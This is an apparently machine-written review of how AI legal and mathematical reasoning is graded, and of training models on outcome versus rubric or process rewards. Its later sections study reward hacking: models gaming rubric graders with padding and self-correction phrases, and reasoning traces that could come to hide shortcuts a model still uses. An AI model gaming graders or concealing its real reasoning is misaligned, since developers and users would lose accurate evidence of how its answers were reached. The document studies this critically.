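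Suppose a model reasons well in 80% of easy cases and gets the order right in 80% of them, and both figures are 40% for hard cases. Suppose also that the two are independent within each group. If half of the cases are easy, the order will be right for 67% of the well-reasoned answers and only 50% of the others, even though the reasoning has no effect on the order. Mixing strong and weak models would have a similar result. A model could also choose the order first and then write rulings to fit it. To test whether the reasoning affects the order, researchers could change one ruling in a model's reasoning and have the model continue from there, much as Han and colleagues did with flawed arguments.

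#### Smaller conclusions and unchecked citations

LEGIT still grades issue correctness by comparing conclusions. For most issues, the lawyers were instructed to check only whether the model accepted or rejected the argument as the judge had. Suppose a model correctly rules that the insured man's death had no external cause, but does so because it claims choking never counts as one. Lee and colleagues give choking as an example of an external cause, so the model's reason is false, but the answer gets full credit because the ruling matches the judge's.

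As with conclusion items, two answers that cover the same issues and make the same rulings get the same score, whatever reasons they give. Breaking a case into more issues makes false reasons easier to catch, but some can still go unnoticed. A model can also score fairly well by guessing. If all six issues in a case had yes-or-no answers, a model that mentioned every issue and guessed each ruling would average 3.5 of the 5 points for reasoning (2 + 3 × ½). Some issues, however, require an exact amount or date, which is much harder to guess.

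The score also ignores citations. A model could support every ruling with an invented precedent and still score 10 out of 10. Lee and colleagues left citations out because matching them against the judgment produced too many false alarms. For one rule about debtors who give away property to avoid paying, they found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers in their data, and any one judgment cites only one or two of them. A fair check would require looking up and reading each case, which the team couldn't do because Korean judgments are not freely available.

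### Four steps at the European Court of Human Rights

For some questions, a court has a fixed sequence of steps that every analysis should follow. When someone complains to the European Court of Human Rights that a state has violated their freedom of expression, the Court asks:

1. whether the state interfered with that freedom;
2. whether the interference had a basis in law;
3. whether it pursued a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime;
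4. whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

If there was an interference, the state has to satisfy all of the last three.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and asked it to analyse them and predict the outcome. One prompt gave no guidance on how to reason, another contained an expert's description of the four steps, and a third contained a strategy that the model had drawn from the Court's guide. Three senior law students graded 60 responses to 22 cases. They marked whether each step was present and scored its comprehensiveness against the Court's assessment from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step.

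| Guidance in the prompt | Steps present | Average comprehensiveness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Strategy from the Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 included nearly every step even without guidance, so checking whether the steps are present hardly separates one answer from another. The predictions aren't informative either, because the Court found a violation in 77% of these cases, and a program that always answered "violation" would have done as well as the model did with either kind of guidance.

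An analysis can include a required step and still get it wrong, as the model's did for *Tergek v. Türkiye*. A prison had withheld letters containing pages printed from the internet. At the second step, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful, then went on to the third and fourth steps. If the interference had no proper legal basis, the analysis should have stopped there with a finding of violation. The model also gave weight to a Turkish judge's ruling for the prisoner, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had later rejected his complaint. The European Court accepted that the interference was lawful and found it proportionate because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages.

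#### A correlation close to zero

Across the 60 responses, comprehensiveness had a correlation of only 0.08 with a correct prediction. Raina and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy is no substitute for measuring reasoning quality. That conclusion is sensible, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. The 95% confidence interval would be about −0.18 to 0.33 if all 60 responses were independent, and it should be wider because many responses concern the same case. Most scores were also close to the top of the scale, so there was little variation from which to detect a correlation.

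The result needn't conflict with the strong correlation in LEGIT. Lee and colleagues compared 12 models of very different ability and scored whether their rulings matched the court's, while Raina and colleagues tested one model and scored how fully it discussed each step. A model can discuss each step fully and still reach the wrong ruling.

The published version of the expert's prompt also has the rule backwards, instructing the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not. If the team sent this instruction, GPT-5.4 seems not to have followed it, since doing so would probably have made the predictions much less accurate.

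#### Model judges and law students

Three model judges graded the same kind of response. Their scores for comprehensiveness correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The judges' scores agreed with one another much more closely (an alpha of 0.41) than the students' scores did (0.09). Raina and colleagues infer that the judges share a grading pattern that differs from the students' and cannot replace human graders.

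The students' low alpha makes this hard to establish. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all their scores were high, so the exact scores carry little information about which answers were better. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how reliable their average is:

reliability of the average = 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge would then correlate with the students' average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks better against that limit than against 1. The study gives good reason to check the judges further before trusting them, but it cannot show how inaccurate they are.

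### Checking each step of a legal argument

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, trained a verifier to mark every step in a legal argument, as some researchers have done in medicine. They used 58,130 court cases from Hong Kong. The verifier gives each step three scores between 0 and 1:

- correctness, which is whether the step fits the facts and follows proper legal logic;
- progressiveness, which is whether it moves the argument towards a judgment;
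- potential, which is how often a model that continues from this step reaches the court's actual decision.

It keeps the lowest of the three and flags the step as an error if that is below 0.5.

In one example, a woman slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator. The model first assumed that the operator was liable no matter how careful it had been. After the check, the model applied the correct rule, which requires only reasonable care, and dismissed the claim because the operator had arranged regular inspections and cleaning. If the operator had been careless, it would have been liable under either rule, and the model would have reached the right decision even with the wrong rule.

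As in medicine, a score for potential would reward the false rule in the second situation. Taking the lowest of the three scores prevents this but creates a problem for sound steps. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Correctness | Progressiveness | Potential | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rule that leads to the court's decision | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Sound argument that usually leads to a different decision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

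Averaging the scores would let both steps pass. Using the lowest score flags both, so the verifier catches the false rule but also marks a good argument as an error because the court decided the other way, even though a dissenting judge could make the same argument in a close case.

When the verifier flags a step, a second stage classifies the error as one of eight types, which legal experts helped define. Each type has its own correction method.

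| Type of error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Misapplied legal principle | The model misreads a legal requirement or does not establish it |
| Mismatch between facts and reasoning | A conclusion contradicts the facts or lacks support in them |
| Compensation | The amount is miscalculated, incomplete or above a legal limit |
| Unenforceable judgment | Nobody could carry out the order in practice |
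| Chain of evidence | The model misjudges how reliable the evidence is or how it fits together |
| Joint liability | The model divides responsibility wrongly among several parties |
| Unaddressed dispute | The model ignores an important point that the parties disagree on |
| Sentencing bias | A penalty departs from the usual standard without justification |

These labels are more useful than a single score for someone correcting an answer. The first two would cover most of the false reasons in the examples so far. There is no separate label for a citation to a case that does not exist or does not support the point.

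Shi and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, and the verifier was right about 85.7% of them, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4. With so few steps, that difference could easily be due to chance. They also took the steps from the cases used for training, which may have inflated the verifier's accuracy. The 85.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 160 steps were errors, because if 80% of the steps were sound, a verifier that accepted everything would score 80%.

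Checking and correcting reasoning steps raised the system's agreement with the court's decisions from 74.5% to 80.3%. This gain is worthwhile, but agreement measures only conclusions, so it doesn't show how many of the right decisions still rested on a bad step.

### More than one valid route to the same outcome

Lee and colleagues chose law partly because they think legal reasoning is easier to grade objectively than medical reasoning. A court judgment gives graders something definite to compare an answer with, but it records only one court's reasoning.

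Suppose a seller lied to a buyer and threatened him, and a court sets the contract aside for fraud without ruling on the threats. A model reaches the same outcome through a careful and accurate argument that the threats amounted to duress. If the tree contains only issues about fraud, the answer scores 5 out of 10, with full points for the outcome and none for the reasoning. A model would also score 5 if it gave no reasons, or if it set the contract aside because nobody had witnessed it, even though most contracts don't need a witness.

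A court's reasoning is least reliable as a reference for grading failed claims. A court that upholds a negligence claim has to address every element, and so must the model, but a court can dismiss a claim if any one element is missing. If a shop took reasonable care and a woman who slipped there was unhurt, one judge might dismiss her claim for lack of breach and another for lack of harm, and both would be right. Failed claims are also the cases in which an answer key hides the most mistakes.

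Lee and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. Their trees include arguments that the parties raised and the court rejected, and their lawyers could give credit for a legally equivalent argument in different words. Neither measure helps with a good ground that nobody raised or that the court left undecided. The trees can also contain arguments that no model could have predicted. In a sample of 306 issues from the training set, 5.2% were claims that had no support in the facts.

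The court may also have relied on information the model was not given. In *Tergek*, the European Court accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed it, but GPT-5.4 had not received the parties' arguments. Its analysis of that step was vague and deserved a low mark, but even a firm, well-argued analysis could have differed from the Court's.

Some rubrics are stricter and also grade the order of the steps. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, awards some of its reasoning points only if the answer takes the steps in the right order. This is reasonable when one step depends on another, as in the European Court's test. But a lawyer who sees that a claim was filed years too late may sensibly start there and never reach the question of fault.

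*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, gives separate scores for the correctness of the result and for *Subsumtion*, the application of a rule to the facts. Readers can therefore find answers that reach the right result but apply the rule poorly, even though the pass mark of 50 out of 100 is for a total that combines these two scores with eight others. The judge compares each answer with a reference solution, so how it scores a valid argument that differs from the reference depends on whether it recognises the argument as valid.

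A fairer reference would list every ground that is sufficient on the facts and accept any of them. Lawyers would have to write these lists, so using published judgments would save much less work. For courts with several judges, concurring opinions, in which judges agree with the outcome but give different reasons, could supply some alternatives. Lawyers could also review only the answers that reached the right order but covered few of the court's issues, and separate valid alternatives from gaps and false reasons. That would show how much the problem affects LEGIT's scores.

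A court's reasons can also be wrong. A trial court signed the Georgia order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and a program that extracts reference traces from judgments would have treated it like any other judgment. Appeal courts correct some of these mistakes, but a dataset of trial judgments may not record the corrections.

For some purposes, though, the court's own reasoning is the right standard. A lawyer preparing for a hearing wants to know which argument will persuade the judge. A model that finds a different valid ground has failed at that task, even though its reasoning is sound. Recall against a judgment measures how well a model anticipates a court, but a grader counting right outcomes that rest on wrong reasons has to decide whether the model's own ground is good law.

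## What happens when models are trained on conclusions or on reasoning scores

Developers can use grades to train a model as well as to test it. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps leading to it. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from mathematics, where steps are easier to check than in medicine or law.

### How an outcome reward reinforces unsound reasoning

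In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a program or a model judge scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others to the same question:

adjustment = (reward for this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

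Suppose a model answers the question about the woman with a pulmonary embolism eight times, and the reward is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Six answers are right, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answers | Reward | Adjustment for each |
|---|---|---|
| Four with the right diagnosis and sound reasons | 1 | +0.58 |
| Two with the right diagnosis and the false claim that pneumonia doesn't cause pain on breathing in | 1 | +0.58 |
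| One with careful reasoning and a wrong diagnosis | 0 | −1.73 |
| One with careless reasoning and a wrong diagnosis | 0 | −1.73 |

The same adjustment applies to every token in an answer, so training makes the false claim about pneumonia more likely along with the sound reasons, and makes the careful steps in the wrong answer less likely. If all eight answers had been right, every adjustment would have been zero and training would not have corrected the false claim.

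*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rewarding only the final answer reinforces wrong steps or discourages correct ones in mathematics. The researchers had a model judge check each step of about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the 388 solutions with the right answer, 194 (50%) contained at least one wrong step. A reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced 350 wrong steps in those solutions and discouraged 1,622 correct steps in the solutions with wrong answers. Nobody checked these step labels by hand, although two of the researchers checked the judge's marks on rubric items.

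An outcome reward can still correct a false reason if that reason leads to the wrong answer on some training questions. A model that applies the false 30-day limit for appeals against federal agencies still earns the reward if the training set contains only early filings, but not when it wrongly concludes that an appeal filed on day 45 is late. Developers could therefore improve outcome training by including cases where the false reasons a model is likely to use would change the conclusion, like the paired cases used for testing.

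### Miracle Steps in mathematics

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then tested it on problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Four doctoral students with advanced mathematical training graded the solutions. They judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the 403 solutions with correct answers (38%).

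The team sorted the flaws into six types. In some solutions, two errors cancelled out or an error did not affect the quantity the question asked for. In others, the model tested a few numbers and declared a rule true for all numbers. In what the team calls a Miracle Step, the solution jumps to the correct result from working that does not lead there. For instance, it might derive x = −827 from a wrong equation and then state on the next line that x = 73, which is correct.

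To find out where such answers come from, the team made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63% for problems with other types of flaw. The model may have memorised some answers from its original training data. Mang and colleagues accept that the evidence is only correlational, and that the model could also have used clues in the question to narrow down the possible answers.

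More capable models make such mistakes too. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by unsound reasoning, human graders found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Newer models have since replaced both, and the team chose the problems because they were hard. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high because it often left out steps that the graders needed to see.

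#### Very low process scores

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, a February 2026 benchmark by Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, reports a much lower figure. They gave 150 mathematics problems to 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model judge checked each step against a short list of necessary steps written by people. Of the 996 correct answers, 66 (6.6%) were what the team calls "lucky guesses", with a process score of 3 or less out of 10.

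This percentage is not a wrong-reason rate. The score starts with the share of valid steps, then takes off up to 5 points for the first error, with the largest deduction for an error at the start. It takes off up to 3 more if the answer has more or fewer steps than the reference. Suppose an answer has eight steps and only the first is wrong. If the reference has five steps, then

score = 10 × 7/8 − 5 − 3 = 0.75

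If the reference also has eight steps, the same answer scores 3.75 and does not count among the 66. The 6.6% therefore leaves out many answers with a real error, and the number of steps can decide whether an answer is included. The judge's scores also correlated with human scores at only 0.64.

#### What the rubric reward changed

Mang and colleagues then trained a second copy of their model with a process reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, with instructions to accept any valid method. It also scored sample solutions, and a small reward model learned to predict those scores. During training, the predicted score replaced the reward for a correct answer.

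Human graders also labelled this model's correct answers. The counts below come from the published comparison of human and model labels.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Sound | Unsound | Wrong-reason rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric score | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The rubric-trained model gave 53 more correct answers with sound reasoning, which benefits users. But the number of correct answers with unsound reasoning hardly changed, and the difference between 38% and 33% could be due to chance.

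The published headline figure is more impressive, a 71% fall in Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. Gemini counted these, and the team excluded any answer that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because a rubric reward could not have corrected it. This may favour the rubric-trained model, which had learned to earn high rubric scores and so may have had more of its flawed answers excluded.

In the same comparison, errors that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more room for small errors. If so, training replaced some serious flaws with minor ones, and the wrong-reason rate would not show that improvement because it counts both kinds equally.

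The gain was also larger when the model had many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of problems with at least one attempt that was correct and judged sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is useful to a developer who can check 1,024 solutions and keep the best, but a patient or a lawyer usually sees one answer.

### A legal model that covered fewer issues

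Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison in law, training Gemma-3-4B to predict the orders of Korean courts. They rewarded one version only for the correct final order and the other with LEGIT's full score, which also gives points for covering the issues the court addressed and deciding them as the court did. Gemma-3-27B graded the answers during training and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded them in the test, so the trained model could not do well just by learning what one grader rewarded.

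The untrained model averaged 4.02 out of 10. Training on the final order raised this to 4.31, and training on the full score raised it to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a Gemma model nearly seven times larger. The model trained on the full score would be expected to do better on that score, but it also predicted the final order more accurately than the model trained only on that order. This suggests that grading the intermediate rulings helped the model reach better conclusions, though Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

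The model trained on the full score decided more issues correctly but covered fewer issues. This is surprising because the score gives points for covering an issue even if the model decides it wrongly.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the model benefited indirectly. In their tests of other models, a wrong ruling on a smaller issue did more harm to the ruling above it than leaving the smaller issue out. Suppose a case has six issues and the model has an even chance of deciding one of them correctly. LEGIT divides 2 points for coverage and 3 for correctness among the issues, so discussing that one earns an average of

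(2 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 ≈ 0.58 points

The final order is worth 5 points. If discussing the issue lowers the chance of the right order by more than about 12 percentage points (0.58/5), the model scores higher on average by leaving it out. The trained model may have dropped issues for this reason, but this is conjecture. Comparing its coverage of issues with that of the model trained only on the final order would help test this. If coverage fell equally in both, the points for individual issues would be a less likely cause.

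Leaving out doubtful issues can also make a model's reasoning look sounder while making it less useful. A grader who counts false statements will find fewer in a shorter analysis, so the wrong-reason rate could fall while the model stops mentioning the arguments on which a lawyer most needs advice. Researchers who train models on reasoning scores should therefore report separately how many of the relevant issues the models address.

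Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents raised its score by about 0.4 points and improved coverage as well as correctness. Lee and colleagues propose combining this with training.

### The comparison that medicine still needs

A medical equivalent would train one model on diagnoses and an identical one on reasoning scores, then have physicians grade the reasons each gave for its correct diagnoses. MedGuideX comes closest to this. Physicians compared explanations for correctly diagnosed cases, but the comparison was between a small trained model and GPT-5, so the result cannot show the effect of changing the reward. MamaReason also used reinforcement learning, but its main results are about diagnostic accuracy.

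Physicians would have to grade about 550 correct diagnoses from each model for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the wrong-reason rate from 38% to 30%. They should also record how many diseases each answer considered, in case the medical model learned to leave out the difficult ones, as the legal model did.

### Rewarding steps and checkpoints

A single score for a whole answer has the same defect as an outcome reward, because it reinforces every step in a high-scoring answer. Xie and colleagues tried to correct this by attaching rubric marks to individual steps. GPT-5 compared right and wrong solutions to each training problem and wrote three kinds of rubric item: recommended steps, common mistakes, and optional insights. A model judge then decided which items each answer matched and which step each item concerned. The training adjustment for each step combined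 the outcome reward with that step's marks.

In the embolism example, this method could discourage the sentence about pneumonia and still reinforce the rest of the answer, but only if the rubric listed that mistake. Rubric writers would therefore still face the difficulty of foreseeing errors.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% final-answer accuracy when trained with step rewards. It averaged 69.0% when a rubric score applied to the whole answer, as in Rubrics as Rewards, and 67.3% with a strong outcome-only method.

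The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. On 30 competition problems, a model judge found no wrong steps in the 14 correct answers from the model trained on step rewards, and found wrong steps in 2 of the 12 correct answers from the model trained on whole-answer scores. Even if the judge made no mistakes, finding 0 flawed answers out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%. Xie and colleagues call their measure the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", but it is the share of all answers that are correct and contain only correct steps, and it doesn't measure whether those steps produced the answer.

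*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (November 2025) separates factual criteria from process criteria, so a developer could in principle see whether a model is improving its facts or its steps. According to Xie and colleagues, however, the method combines the marks into one score for the whole answer, so training loses the distinction. Their own version averaged 63.2% on the same benchmarks, a figure that again measures only final answers.

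#### Checkpoints from a model's own answers

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, avoid relying on a stronger model to supply the reasoning. They have a model answer each question about an image several times, keep the correct answers, and ask a language model to list the steps those answers have in common. These steps become checkpoints, and

process reward = checkpoints met / all checkpoints

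The training reward is a weighted average of this and the outcome reward. The method produced checkpoints for 26,144 of 38,870 training questions, averaging about three and a half per question.

Jia and colleagues reason that a step found in many correct answers is probably necessary, while one found in only a few may be spurious. This should remove many accidental errors. But a mistake a model makes regularly can also appear in most of its correct answers. If a model usually excluded pneumonia with the false claim about pain, the claim could become a checkpoint, and training would reward it directly.

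The judge also marks checkpoints from the text alone, which saves computation but means a model could earn credit for describing a feature the image does not show. For medical images, where models are known to invent findings, a developer would need a separate check.

Jia and colleagues measure reasoning with "strict accuracy", which counts an answer only if it is correct and agrees with the reasoning before it. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.0% on ordinary accuracy and 45.2% on strict accuracy across five benchmarks. The 3.8-point gap consists of correct answers that contradict their reasoning, such as an answer of 20 after working that leads to 11. Strict accuracy still counts a correct answer that follows consistently from a false premise, so it would miss most of the wrong reasons that matter to a doctor or lawyer.

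### The objection to rewarding visible reasoning

A model can raise its reasoning score by reasoning better or just by writing text that the grader prefers. The grader sees only the text, so the reward is the same. A model that has memorized an answer could learn to write a careful derivation before it while still getting the answer from memory. Graders would then find fewer Miracle Steps, even though the shortcut that caused them remained.

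Xie and colleagues found signs of such a change in style. The untrained model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per answer, while the model trained on whole-answer rubric scores averaged 25.4. They argue that the trained model had learned to recheck and rewrite its work to raise its score, often until it ran out of space.

Their figures have other possible explanations. By their broader definition, which also counts repeated headings and paragraphs, 48.1% of the rubric-trained model's answers got stuck in loops, compared with 56.8% of the untrained model's. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on outcomes alone, so reinforcement learning in general may have caused some of the extra phrases.

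#### The submitted analysis and the reasoning trace

How strong the objection is depends on which text the grader scores. A doctor or client relies on the analysis in the reply, so it is worth training a model to write sound analysis there, whether or not that analysis produced the conclusion.

The reasoning trace is useful mainly as evidence of how the model reached its answer. If developers reward traces for looking good, they may lose that evidence, because the training can teach a model to stop writing down a shortcut it still uses. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it withholds reasoning traces from automated graders during training.

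Grading only the reply may not fully protect the reasoning trace from the effects of training, since the same model writes both and habits learned in one could carry over to the other. The mathematical experiments by Xie and colleagues cannot settle this because they were run with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so the graded working was also the text a user would read.

#### The reply from those who reward process

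Researchers who favour process rewards reply that outcome rewards also encourage shortcuts. Mang and colleagues point out that training on the final answer rewards a remembered result as much as a derived one, which strengthens the model's habit of skipping the derivation. Reasoning can therefore be flawed even when it isn't graded, though its faults may then be easier to see.

They also point out that the models' conclusions improved. If rubric training taught models only to write attractive explanations, it should not have raised accuracy in mathematics or improved predictions of Korean court orders. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, but the gains in mathematics may have another source. GPT-5 and Gemini wrote the rubrics, so training on them also passed on some of the stronger models' knowledge of how to solve the problems. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not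 separate this effect from the benefit of using a rubric.

Mang and colleagues also deny that their model learned to earn points by writing more, citing a correlation of −0.24 between an answer's length and whether the judge verified it as correct. That correlation does not rule this out. A model games a grader when it gains reward without improving its answers, so the relevant correlation is between length and the rubric score. Harder problems could also explain the negative correlation, because they tend to need longer answers and cause more mistakes.

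Xie and colleagues instead calculate the outcome and rubric adjustments separately, which they say removes the incentive to game the rubric. It probably reduces the incentive, since looping fell to 26.5%. But a step the judge rates favorably still receives a positive adjustment, and the model still used 14.8 self-correction phrases per answer.

A direct test would repeat the planted-error experiments on a model before and after rubric training. If the trained model wrote sounder reasons but more often ignored the planted errors without comment, the objection would hold for that model. Human graders would still have to check whether the reasons were sound.
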